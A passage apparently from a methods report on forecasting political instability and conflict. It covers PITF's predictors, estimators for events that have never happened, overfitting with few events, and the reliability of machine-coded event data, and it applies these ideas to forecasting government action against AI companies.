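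Different responses can also have different thresholds. Asking an embassy to update its evacuation plan takes little work, so a 2 percent risk may be enough. Sending peacekeepers is expensive, so it needs a much higher probability. A single alarm for both will come too late for the embassy or too often for the peacekeepers.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

At a precision of 7 percent, an official who ignores every alarm will be right 93 percent of the time. Over a few years this looks like good judgment, but the rare mistake may do serious harm. The best threshold on paper can therefore fail in practice, because people stop listening after many false alarms.

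Goldstone gives other reasons why policy and intelligence professionals have been reluctant to use the models. Analysts traditionally try to work out what the main actors want and are likely to do. A quantitative model replaces this with abstract indicators and appears to ignore a country's history and culture. Analysts also believe that their own knowledge will usually produce forecasts at least as good as the model's.

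Their objection has some merit. Because the model can't predict triggers, it leaves officials with a list of high-risk countries and no obvious next step. Goldstone expects the most errors for moderately unstable countries, where the outcome depends on whether a large enough shock occurs.

A more specific warning doesn't guarantee action either. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and what appeared to be preparations to exterminate Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April. PITF's model could not have helped even if it had existed then, because it makes no forecasts for countries already in an episode of instability, and PITF counts October 1990 to July 2001 in Rwanda as one continuous episode.

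Headquarters decided against acting on Dallaire's cable even though it was precise, with a named place, a source and a proposed response. Better forecasts would not solve that problem. Agreeing in advance on how to respond to a given warning might help, because officials would no longer have to persuade others to act each time. The project to build VIEWS forecasts into the rules for releasing food-crisis money takes this approach.

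### Events that have never happened

PITF had 117 onsets to learn from. For some state actions on AI there may be no past cases, and the observed rate of zero is not a sensible forecast. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a probability from such a record, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose ten countries have each had a major AI company for four years and no government has taken one over, which gives a record of 0 events in 40 country-years.

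**Laplace's rule of succession** estimates the chance of an event on the next occasion as (S + 1)/(n + 2), where S is the number of past events and n the number of past occasions. This is the same as adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. With no past events, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), or 2.4 percent for the invented record. The rule follows from assuming at the start that every rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. It has long been controversial, and Zabell (1989) mentions in *The Rule of Succession* that Venn and Keynes were among those who ridiculed it.

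**The Jeffreys estimate** adds half an event and half a non-event, which gives (S + 0.5)/(n + 1). Its starting assumption puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 100 percent. The result for the invented record is 1.2 percent.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on an event's probability, not a best guess. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no events on n independent occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so the limit after 40 country-years without an event is 7.5 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication and have treated more than 30 patients.

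| Country-years without an event | Laplace | Jeffreys | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 60% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.75% |

With five country-years, the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates are six percentage points apart, and the rule of three is outside its valid range (the exact limit is 45 percent). With 400 country-years, the two estimates differ by only about a tenth of a point. But Laplace's estimate stays at nearly twice Jeffreys' however long the record gets, so the choice still matters for a rare event with serious consequences.

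In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose another point estimate, 2/(5n), which gives 1 percent for the invented record. They warn against combining several rule-of-three limits in one calculation, because each limit is pessimistic and the pessimism compounds.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case where a single limit was misleading. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's limit as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out under 2 percent. The paper's best estimate of that rate gave about 5 percent, so the "cautious" assumption about the test had made the disorder look less likely.

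Winkler and colleagues mainly criticize the starting assumptions of Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate. Both initially give a 50 percent chance that the true rate is above one in two, which is implausible for a rare event. The alternative is to start from the rate in a reference class. In one of their examples, doctors give a new contrast agent, a substance that improves medical images, to 167 patients and see no serious reactions. Laplace's rule would put the risk at 0.6 percent. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. Winkler and colleagues start from that rate, give it as much weight as data on 28 patients, and estimate a risk of 0.022 percent. The choice of weight is a judgment that affects the answer considerably, but readers can see it and argue with it.

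*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simple adjustment to the rule, which estimates the chance of an event in the next year as 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. The rule would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50 percent in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons. The essay adds a number M to the denominator, making it 1/(n + M + 2), and chooses M so that the estimate for the first year is reasonable. With M at 50, the estimate after 73 years without nuclear war is 1 in 125, compared with 1 in 75 under Laplace's rule.

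For the invented AI record, suppose that governments took over companies in comparable industries about once in 100 company-years, and that a forecaster gives this as much weight as 100 country-years of direct evidence. The estimate after n country-years becomes 1/(n + 100), which is 0.95 percent after five country-years, 0.7 percent after 40 and 0.2 percent after 400. Laplace's estimate after five country-years is 15 times as high. When the record is short, most of the forecast comes from the reference class, so the choice of reference class deserves more attention than the choice of formula.

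Estimates from Laplace's rule can also depend on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a seismologist treats the decade as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Treating it as ten one-year trials gives 48 percent. In Sevilla and Erdil's version, the chance of at least one event in the next t years, after T years without one, is t/(T + t), which is 50 percent here whatever the unit. The unit hardly matters for short forecasts. Counting the invented AI record in months instead of years moves Laplace's estimate for one country's next year from 2.38 to 2.43 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, gives too high a chance when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

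Small risks add up quickly across countries. For all ten countries together, next year adds ten country-years to the 40 already observed, so the same formula gives a 10/50, or 20 percent, chance of at least one takeover. This calculation overstates the evidence by treating each country-year as independent, because governments watch each other and all ten were observed during the same four years.

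Forecasters can also study more common events that come before the rare one. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) used statistical forecasting models to estimate the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election, which has never happened. Gelman (2005) explains the reasoning in a blog post, *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*. After about 50 elections without a tie, Laplace's rule would put the chance of one at 1/52. Gelman prefers to estimate from data how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie, and then use a model to estimate the chance of an exact tie. The risk analyst Jim Hammitt objected that the usual methods work on a count of zero just as they do on any other count. Gelman agreed only in part, because with no events the result depends too heavily on the starting assumption.

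For AI, a forecaster could use the lower rungs of the takeover ladder as the more common events. Suppose that governments had compelled production in 4 of the 40 invented country-years, and that in older industries one such order in 20 led to a takeover. The estimate would be 10 percent × 5 percent, or 0.5 percent per country-year. The forecaster would need to raise this estimate to include takeovers that happen without an earlier order.

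## Choosing predictors

A forecasting model needs each predictor as a number that exists for every place and period. A fact such as "this region has seen a lot of fighting" might become the number of months since the last battle death. Researchers call this conversion feature engineering. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a model for forecasting conflict deaths, uses several hundred such variables. It turns the record of past deaths alone into deaths in earlier months, the time since the last event, violence in nearby areas, and terms that let the effect of old violence fade.

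Each variable involves choices that can affect the forecast. If the effect of past events is assumed to fade, for example, the modeler must choose how fast. The 2019 version of VIEWS used a half-life of 12 months, so violence counted half as much after a year. Von der Maase (2025) points out in *The Currents of Conflict* that the builders of VIEWS gave little explicit justification for that number.

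### How PITF reduced its list to four variables

Goldstone and colleagues took candidate variables from a wide survey of conflict research and from experts' suggestions. Most of the candidates added nothing, although the team had expected to need many variables and a separate model for each type of crisis. A partial list of the rejected variables has 38 entries, including income per person, economic growth, inflation, inequality, oil exports, ethnic diversity and the share of young people in the population.

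They kept a variable if it helped the model tell onsets from stable controls in all three sets of controls. They dropped variables that had no statistically significant relationship with instability, as well as significant ones that made no appreciable difference to accuracy. More complicated methods, including neural networks, did not do substantially better. Because all three samples contained the same 117 onsets, comparing results across them could reveal a variable that worked only because of an unusual set of controls, but not one that happened to fit those onsets.

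Four variables survived:

- **Infant mortality**, relative to the world average in the same year. The odds of instability were 6.6 times as high for a country at the 75th percentile as for one at the 25th.
- **Conflict in neighboring countries**, a yes-or-no variable for having at least four neighbors with major armed conflicts. The researchers also tried the number of such neighbors and other cut-offs, but this version gave the most accurate model. It multiplied the odds by 22, but only 11 onsets occurred in such countries, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 142.
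- **State-led discrimination** against at least one minority, which roughly doubled the odds. It raised the risk of civil war but had no significant effect on regime changes.
- **Regime type**, which was by far the most powerful predictor.

### Five regime types from one scale

The usual measure of regime type was the Polity scale, which combines several components, so countries with very different political systems can get the same middling score. Goldstone and colleagues instead defined five regime types using two of those components, how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how competitive its political participation is.

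| Regime type | Description | Examples | Odds of instability (full autocracy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for power, and repressed participation | North Korea, Saudi Arabia | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | Competitive elections or substantial participation, but not both | Singapore, Jordan | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but with flaws in the voting or in participation | – | 6.2 |
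| Partial democracy with factionalism | The same, with polarized blocs that refuse to compromise | Venezuela in the early 2000s, Thailand before the 2006 coup | 36.9 |
| Full democracy | Free elections and well-established participation | Costa Rica, Uruguay | 2.7 (not significantly different from 1) |

If a full autocracy had a 0.3 percent chance of an onset of instability in a given year, an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism would have about a 10 percent chance. A single scale from autocracy to democracy would not capture this, because both ends are fairly stable and the countries in the middle differ in risk by a factor of six.

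Goldstone and colleagues favor the explanation that states are in danger when their elites are divided. Most states are much stronger than their potential rebels, and a united government can defeat an insurgency. In a factional partial democracy, however, rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, and often mobilize mass support and intimidate voters.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders took low-level violence into account when they identified factionalism. If so, the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to the model, and the effect of regime type did not change significantly. This answers Vreeland's objection well, but a related problem remains. Coders have to judge whether factionalism is present, and a coder who knows that a country collapsed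 may be more likely to see factionalism in the years before.

The model also depended on experts continuing to code its variables. Baillie, Howe and colleagues report in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021) that nobody had updated the discrimination variable since 2009, so the model could no longer produce new forecasts. Their replacement uses only regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis, all from regularly updated public data.

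### Significant variables that do not help prediction

A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it isn't necessarily useful for forecasting. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke showed in 2010 that focusing on significant relationships does not necessarily improve predictions of conflict, as Mueller and Rauh (2018) note in *Reading Between the Lines*.

With enough data, even a small difference in risk becomes statistically significant, but it still doesn't separate countries that will have an onset from those that won't very well. Suppose that some condition doubles the risk of an onset and that half of all countries have it. In 7,500 country-years with 150 onsets, 100 onsets would occur in countries with the condition and 50 in countries without it. Chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 10,000 tries, so the result is highly significant.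 But the annual risk is 2.7 percent with the condition and 1.3 percent without it, and a forecast based on the condition has an AUC of only 0.59.

A variable can also be significant because it carries the same information as another. Goldstone and colleagues found that income and population size, which predicted instability in earlier models, became insignificant when added to PITF's four variables. They also tested the ten variables from James Fearon and David Laitin's well-known civil war model on the same data. Those variables correctly classified 71 percent of onsets, compared with 82 percent for PITF's four.

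Research on the causes of conflict can also suggest poor predictors. Commodity prices are central to recent work on these causes, because a fall in the price of a country's exports can make it poorer. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) added the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports, to their forecasting model and got no consistent improvement. A price shock may well cause some conflicts and still be a poor warning sign, since most price shocks are not followed by war.

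### Predicting where and predicting when

All four of PITF's variables are structural, meaning they change slowly. This helps explain why its model was better at picking out countries than years. Some popular variables in conflict research, such as mountainous terrain, do not change at all.

A structural variable can even shift a forecast in the wrong direction. Mueller and Rauh (2018) give the example of the Polity score, a measure of democracy. Democratic countries have fewer civil wars than others, so a simple model predicts less risk when the score rises. Within a single country, however, the score tends to rise before a war, so the model's risk estimate falls just before the fighting starts. In 2011, the Fragile States Index scores for Syria, Libya and Egypt were likewise still improving right before the violence.

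To test how well existing models predicted timing, Mueller and Rauh split each forecast into the country's usual level of risk and a part based on changes within the country over time. They trained each model on data up to a given year, forecast the next year's onsets, and repeated this for each year from 1996 to 2014. The table gives the AUC for civil war onsets, first for the whole forecast and then for the part based on changes alone.

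| Predictors | Whole forecast | Changes within countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's usual risk and nothing else | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Rainfall (Africa) | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Economic and political variables | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Event data and structural variables | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Counts of conflict words in the news, with some other variables | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Newspaper topics | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The first row shows why a high AUC can be misleading. A model that only predicts that wars will start where they started before scores 0.81, about as well as most of the others, even though it has no information about timing. Most of the other models lose much of their accuracy without differences between countries to draw on.

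The last row is Mueller and Rauh's own model. They collected more than 700,000 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Economist* and used an algorithm to sort the words into 15 topics. A topic is a weighted list of words that tend to appear together. One topic contained words such as "court" and "case", and others were about fighting. The model's predictors were each topic's share of a country's coverage in a year.

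Some of the most useful signals were topics that became less common. Coverage of court proceedings tended to shrink before a conflict, which a search for words like "attack" would not reveal. The words in the topics also changed as new kinds of war emerged. One conflict topic included "Serb" and "gulf" in 1995, and "terrorist" and "Sunni" by 2015. The results were weaker for smaller armed conflicts. The topics scored 0.77 for the whole forecast, compared with 0.75 for each country's usual risk, but they were still much better on timing (0.73 compared with 0.47).

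Newspaper text does not predict triggers, but it may show that tension is rising, so that a trigger would be more dangerous.

### The hard problem

The best predictor of violence is recent violence. In their later paper, Mueller and Rauh counted any month with at least one death as a month of conflict, and the first such month after a peaceful one as an onset. Right after a conflict stopped, the chance of a new onset was close to 40 percent a month. In countries that had been peaceful for more than ten years, it was about 0.2 percent. Almost 90 percent of onsets came within two years of the previous conflict.

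Mueller and Rauh call forecasting in countries without recent violence the "hard problem". A warning is more useful there because officials already know that a country just out of a war is in danger, and because a first outbreak can start a cycle of violence that lasts for decades. Mueller and Rauh built three models for about 190 countries and tested them on the months from 2005 to 2020. The first model used only how long it had been since a month with any conflict deaths, since one with at least 50, and since one with at least 500. The second used topics from more than 4 million news articles, and the third used both kinds of data.

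| Predictors | AUC, all onsets | AUC, no deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In the hard cases, conflict history alone is hardly better than guessing, and a model that combines it with news gets all of its accuracy from the news. There are so few hard cases that the news seems to add nothing to conflict history when accuracy is measured across all onsets. Adding PITF-style variables, such as regime type and child mortality, did not consistently improve the combined model.

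The AUC of 0.79 is impressive for countries that have had a decade of peace, but it doesn't make the warnings precise. If the monthly risk is 0.2 percent and the countries flagged by an alarm have ten times that risk, 98 percent of the alarms would still be false.

PITF, by contrast, found no evidence that earlier crises raised the risk of new ones. This is probably in part because it merged crises less than five years apart, so most of the relapses that conflict history predicts well did not count as onsets. Whether history is a good predictor therefore depends on how the forecaster defines the event.

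### Forecasts from conflict history alone

Von der Maase's *The Currents of Conflict* tests how much a full forecasting system gains from variables other than past conflict. It uses only past conflict deaths to forecast which map cells in Africa would have fighting in each month from 2015 to 2017. The method fits smooth curves to the history of each cell and its surroundings and extends them into the future. The final model used four variables, hundreds fewer than the full VIEWS system.

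*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) went further with HydraNet, a neural network that finds its own patterns in past violence. HydraNet treats the monthly maps of deaths like frames of a film and predicts the next ones. The test covered 2016 to 2018, again in Africa, and compared HydraNet with the 2020 version of VIEWS.

| Test | Score | Conflict history only | Full VIEWS system |
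|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, 2015–2017 | Average precision | 0.270 | 0.277 |
| | AUC | 0.932 | 0.948 |
| HydraNet, 2016–2018 | Average precision | 0.304 | 0.272 |
| | AUC | 0.907 | 0.921 |
| | Brier score | 0.009 | 0.005 |

Average precision summarizes a model's precision as the alarm threshold falls and the model catches more of the events. Higher is better, and random guessing would score about 0.005 in the HydraNet test. HydraNet beat the full system on this measure, but von der Maase had designed it mainly to maximize average precision. Its Brier score was worse than VIEWS's and also worse than the 0.007 for a forecast of no change. HydraNet may rank places by risk well, but its probabilities need correcting before anyone uses them to make decisions.

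A third model, ShapeFinder, searches for past conflicts whose pattern over space and time resembles the last 12 months, and uses what happened next as its forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) compared it with VIEWS forecasts of deaths in Africa and the Middle East for 2022 and 2023. ShapeFinder had the smaller error in over 62 percent of map cells, though often by very little. The comparison somewhat favors ShapeFinder, because VIEWS made its forecasts live and used a system optimized for 36 months ahead, while the test covered only six months.

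Other variables still seem to help a little. Mittermaier and colleagues compared a model using the full set of VIEWS variables with simple forecasts from conflict history. For each year from 2018 to 2023, their main model's error was between 0.3 and 10 percent lower than the best simple forecast's. The model also used a more advanced method, so the extra variables may not explain all of the improvement.

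Models score well on these tests mostly by predicting that wars will continue. Both ShapeFinder and VIEWS forecast too few deaths when violence jumped. Von der Maase's four-variable model did well for the first three months of 2015 but much worse in April, partly because a Nigerian offensive had pushed back the armed group Boko Haram. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that such models have limited value for predicting onsets and escalation because they extend past patterns into the future. It proposes news text as a remedy.

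### Candidate predictors of state action on AI

A useful predictor of state action on AI must be measurable before the state acts and must differ between cases where the state acted and cases where it did not. The table covers seven candidates.

| Predictor | How to measure it | Does it vary enough to learn from? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers already on the books | Number of compulsory steps on a fixed list that the government could take against an AI company without a new law | A lot between countries, but little over time |
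| Officials' public threats | Monthly number of statements by ministers or agency heads that propose a specific compulsory step | Yes, both between countries and over time |
| Security incidents | Publicly reported thefts, breaches and serious misuse of AI systems, graded on a fixed scale | Yes for minor incidents, but serious ones are rare |
| Jumps in model capability | Rise in the best score on a fixed set of tests since the previous quarter | Over time, but it is nearly the same for every government |
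| War | Whether the state is in an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths that year | Too little among the few countries with leading AI companies |
| Elections | Months until the next national election, and whether power has just changed hands | Yes, and many election dates are known in advance |
| Public opinion | Share of adults who want stricter control of AI, from a survey that repeats the same question | Slowly, and few countries are likely to have comparable surveys |

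Legal powers are the closest equivalent to PITF's structural variables. A government that can act by letter or decree faces fewer obstacles than one that needs a vote in parliament. This difference may help predict which governments will act, but a law in force for decades can't explain why one of them acts in a particular month. Coding the variable also takes legal judgment, because lawyers may disagree about whether an old emergency law covers an AI model.

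Threats are the most promising predictor of when a state will act. They are public and dated, and can specify the measure under consideration. But officials also make threats to get concessions, or float ideas that their colleagues later reject. For example, the mandatory review that the White House was studying in May 2026 had become voluntary by June. A forecaster should therefore record every threat, including those that led to nothing, because starting with the actions and looking back for threats would overestimate how often threats are carried out.

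Security incidents have a similar problem. Some may become public only because the government responded to them. In a dataset compiled afterwards, such incidents would seem to predict state action almost perfectly, though no forecaster could have known about them in time. The dataset should record the date each incident became public and leave out any that became public after the forecast.

The size of a dataset is most misleading when the predictor is AI capability. Following 20 governments for 12 quarters gives 240 observations, but all 20 face the same new AI models at the same time, so there are only 12 different values of capability to learn from. If three governments act in the same quarter, a forecasting model could attribute their actions to the latest jump in capability when in fact they copied each other or reacted to the same incident.

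It isn't clear whether an upcoming election should make a government more or less likely to act on AI. It might act before the election to please worried voters, or wait until afterwards to avoid a fight with business. When there is no theoretical reason to expect one direction, forecasters have to estimate it from the data, which requires more events. The expected effect of public opinion is clearer, but a yearly survey can't help much in forecasting a decision that takes weeks.

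The success of conflict history as a predictor suggests an eighth candidate, how recently the government took compulsory action against any technology company. This is easy to date and draws on more cases than AI alone. It would probably improve the overall score but, like conflict history, it would not help forecast a government's first action.

### How a few events produce false patterns

With eight candidate predictors and very few events, a model is likely to fit patterns that arose by chance, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose that a dataset has 40 country-years, five of which contain a state action against an AI company, and that a coin flip decides whether each predictor is "yes" or "no" in each country-year.

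A coin flipped once for each of the five events has a 1 in 16 chance of landing the same way every time, or 2 × (1/2)⁵. With seven coins, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (15/16)⁷, or 36 percent. With 38 coins, one for each variable on PITF's partial list of rejects, it is 91 percent. A researcher who tried that many variables would very probably find one that was "always present" or "always absent" when governments acted, even if none of them had anything to do with it.

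Combining predictors in one model makes this worse. By luck, each meaningless predictor will have a slightly different average in the five country-years with an event than in the other 35. A model such as logistic regression adds up these accidental differences. If the predictors are independent and follow a bell curve, the AUC on the data used to build the model will be roughly:

apparent AUC ≈ Φ(√((k/2) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)))

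Here k is the number of predictors, n₁ the number of cases with the event and n₀ the number without it. Φ converts the square root into a probability using the normal distribution. With seven predictors, five events and 35 non-events, the square root is 0.89 and the apparent AUC is 0.81.

| Meaningless predictors | 5 events, 35 non-events | 117 onsets, 351 controls (PITF) | True AUC on new cases |
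|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A model fitted to five events with seven random numbers as predictors looks about as accurate as a respected model of political instability. Fitted to PITF's sample, the same seven predictors would look hardly better than guessing. Adding country-years without an event does little to help. With 3,500 non-events instead of 35, the apparent AUC would still be 0.80, because the small number of events limits the model.

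Baillie and colleagues cite the political scientist Christopher Achen's recommendation to use no more than three predictors in a model of this kind. They had 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years and added predictors one at a time until another no longer improved the forecasts. They ended up with three predictors, or about 36 onsets for each. PITF had about 29 onsets for each of its four variables. At either ratio, five events are too few to support even one predictor.

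A forecaster of state action on AI can still use predictors, but their weights have to come mainly from reasoning and from older industries. If the base rate for a takeover is 0.7 percent a year, and the forecaster judges that a specific public threat triples the odds, the forecast after such a threat is 2.1 percent. The forecaster should write down the multiplier and the definition of a threat before seeing the outcomes, and apply any later change only to new forecasts.

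## Event data: what machine-read news records and misses

Threats and security incidents can serve as predictors only if someone records them, with dates, as they happen. Conflict forecasters get such records from event data, which list who did what to whom and when. Software extracts most of these data from news reports. Similar software could record officials' threats against AI companies, but experience with conflict data suggests it would miss many and misread others.

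### How a sentence becomes a record

Schrodt illustrates the process with a report from Baghdad that "Iraqi leaders criticized Turkey on Monday for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq". TABARI, a coding program from the early 2000s, handles such a sentence in four steps:

1. Find the actors. The program looks up nouns and names in a dictionary, where "Iraqi leaders" has the code for the Iraqi government.
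2. Find the actions. A second dictionary gives "criticized" the code 111 and "bombing" the code 223.
3. Work out from the grammar who did each thing to whom.
4. Add a date, which in older systems was usually the story's date of publication.

| Actor | Action | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi government | Criticize (111) | Turkey | Date of publication |
| Turkey | Bomb (223) | Kurdish rebels in Iraq | Date of publication |

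The second date may well be wrong, because the bombing came before the criticism. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) describes bigger problems with this method. A dictionary can't recognize a phrase that nobody has entered, and the open verb dictionary still had no entry for roadside bombings after more than twenty years of work. Dictionaries also handle context poorly. "Rolled into town" means one thing after "an aid convoy" and another after "an armored column".

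Their own program, which produces the POLECAT dataset, uses language models instead. It uses them to identify which types of event an article reports and then to answer questions about the details. For the sentence "Hindu nationalists rioted against Muslim shops in Delhi last week", the first questions are who rioted and who the target was. The program then puts each answer into a new question, such as "Who did Hindu nationalists riot against?", to check the other answer. Finally, it links names to Wikipedia articles, so that "President Obama" and "Barack Obama" count as one person, and works out the date from "last week".

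### The main datasets

ICEWS, the Pentagon system from 2007, was the most expensive. Parus Analytics puts its funding at $40 million for 2007–2011. According to Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, the software extracted more than 25 million events from 45 million stories published since 1991. GDELT (Global Data on Events, Location and Tone), which Kalev Leetaru runs, is also fully automated and covers the whole world.

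At ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), people read the reports and code the events. ACLED counts battles, explosions, violence against civilians and mob violence, and publishes weekly updates. UCDP's staff go through nearly 50,000 news items and other reports a year to produce the death counts that VIEWS tries to forecast.

POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, covers events since 2018 and draws on more than 1,000 sources in seven languages, according to the *POLECAT Documentation*. It uses 18 event types, compared with more than 250 codes in the scheme behind ICEWS, according to *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026). Halterman's team built the software in seven months, whereas the main dictionary-based programs each took about four years.

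Before coding events, POLECAT's software removes financial stories, stories mainly about crime, and sentences about things that did not happen. These filters are reasonable for tracking political violence, but they could easily discard a report that a government is buying shares in an AI company or restricting chip exports, because both are also financial news.

### What ICEWS forecast

In *Stepping into the Future* (2012), Ward, Metternich and colleagues describe the models their team built for ICEWS. The models covered 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area. Every month, they forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crises and international crises up to three months ahead.

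Each type of crisis had its own model, which combined event data with structural variables. The rebellion model, for example, counted demands, disapproval, rejections and threats between the government and the opposition. These exchanges very rarely led to rebellion, and were most likely to where one or two ethnic groups had no share of power. A count of threats was therefore a weak signal until the model took the country's politics into account.

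Ward and colleagues call the forecasts highly accurate, with few false alarms or misses, and report about the same performance on new data as on old. On its web page, Lockheed Martin claims an accuracy of "more than 80 percent" in one place and "greater than 90%" in another, without defining accuracy. By then, the system covered 167 countries and forecast six months ahead.

As PITF's results showed, high accuracy means little when the event is rare. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* tested another model that combined structural and event data, in 25 countries where crises occurred in about 6 percent of half-month periods. The model's accuracy usually exceeded 90 percent, but its precision and recall (the share of actual crises it caught) were too low for practical use.

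*WIRED* unfairly criticized ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring. The project covered only Asia at the time, as Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) points out. A more serious doubt is whether the event data improved the forecasts. Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consultancy, credits the data as the core of ICEWS's accuracy. But in 2017 Schrodt concluded that event data and structural variables had so far mostly been substitutes, so using both added little.

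### EMBERS and its test against a human-made record

IARPA tested its protest-forecasting system, EMBERS, more strictly. From November 2012, the system automatically emailed its alerts to independent evaluators in real time. Analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, read newspapers from ten Latin American countries and compiled a monthly list of protests to score the alerts against. The list left out any protest that the newspapers did not report.

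Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, explain the scoring. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. It could earn up to one point each for the date, the location, the type of protest and the group. The date score was:

date score = 1 − min(days off, 7)/7

Suppose an alert predicts that teachers in Caracas will hold a peaceful protest over wages on March 3, but medical workers hold one there on March 5 instead. The alert gets 0.71 for the date, 1 for the location, 1 for the type and 0 for the group, a total of 2.71 out of 4.

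The rules for pairing alerts with protests were generous. An alert could match any protest in the same country within seven days, and an algorithm chose the pairs that gave the highest total score. Where protests were common, even a poor alert could match one. The lead time ran until a newspaper reported the protest, so an alert issued after the protest could still count.

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, compare the results with IARPA's targets for the third year:

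| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.8 days |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Quality score (out of 4) | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability score (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.85 | 0.88 |

These results are good, but EMBERS should also beat a simple forecast based on how often protests occurred in the previous three months. In the 2014 evaluation, it scored about 0.4 quality points higher than that forecast, and 1.0 points higher when a match also required the predicted location to be within 300 kilometers of the actual one. In months without unusual unrest, the simple forecast did about as well.

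EMBERS owed much of its success to people announcing large protests in advance. During Brazil's mass protests in June 2013, about 68 percent of its alerts came from a model that searched for calls to protest on a future date. The system followed the growth of the protests but missed their start.

Some failures happened because the software couldn't read dates properly. Protesters in Mexico chose December 1, 2014, and wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognize. In March 2015, the system underestimated a wave of protests in Brazil because its rules for reading dates, which the developers had translated from Spanish into Portuguese, didn't work well enough.

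State actions on AI differ in how much notice they give. A regulator that holds a public consultation publishes its plans and deadlines, which software like EMBERS could pick up. But an agency preparing a sudden order against a company has good reason not to announce it in advance.

### How often event data are wrong

In *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) compared protest records from several datasets. If the datasets were reliable, their counts should have risen and fallen together. In Latin America, the average correlation with MITRE's record was only 0.23 for ICEWS and 0.22 for GDELT, where 1 would be perfect agreement. ICEWS and GDELT, the two automated datasets, had a correlation of 0.32 with each other. The datasets agreed more closely on weekly or monthly counts and during large waves of protest.

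Two of the four researchers had also worked on EMBERS, which relied on MITRE's record, so they had some stake in treating that record as the standard. ICEWS was also designed to follow strategic interactions, often between countries, while MITRE looked for local protests. But the automated datasets did little better when compared with SPEED, a separate record that combines human and machine coding. SPEED and GDELT recorded a protest on the same day in 17 percent of cases, and SPEED and ICEWS in 10 percent.

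According to Schrodt, such errors limit the accuracy of a model with one predictor to the square root of the data's reliability, so data that are 80 percent reliable limit it to about 90 percent. If ICEWS's correlation of 0.23 with MITRE's record were a fair measure of its reliability, the limit would be 48 percent. That is probably too low, since the datasets were built for different purposes, but it shows why a better model can't make up for poor data.

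**False events and duplicates.** Wang and colleagues checked GDELT's protest records against the articles behind them. After they removed duplicates and stories that did not appear to be about current protests, only 49.5 percent of the remaining records referred to actual protests. Of all the records with a working link, 21 percent referred to an actual protest. About 80 percent of ICEWS's filtered records referred to protests, although up to a fifth of its recorded events were duplicates. Neither system was designed to remove duplicates, partly because repeated reports can show that an event is important.

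**Wrong details.** POLECAT's question-answering model scored 0.86 for actors, 0.73 for targets and 0.91 for locations on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. If these scores were independent probabilities of being right, the model would get all three details right about 57 percent of the time. The low score for targets is a problem for a dataset of actions against named companies, because the companies are the targets.

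**Wrong locations.** Halterman and colleagues also tested their software on a hand-coded dataset of political violence in Pakistan. The software assigned the right province or territory to about 60 percent of the roughly 11,000 events they compared. It worked from short summaries, which often left out details in the original articles.

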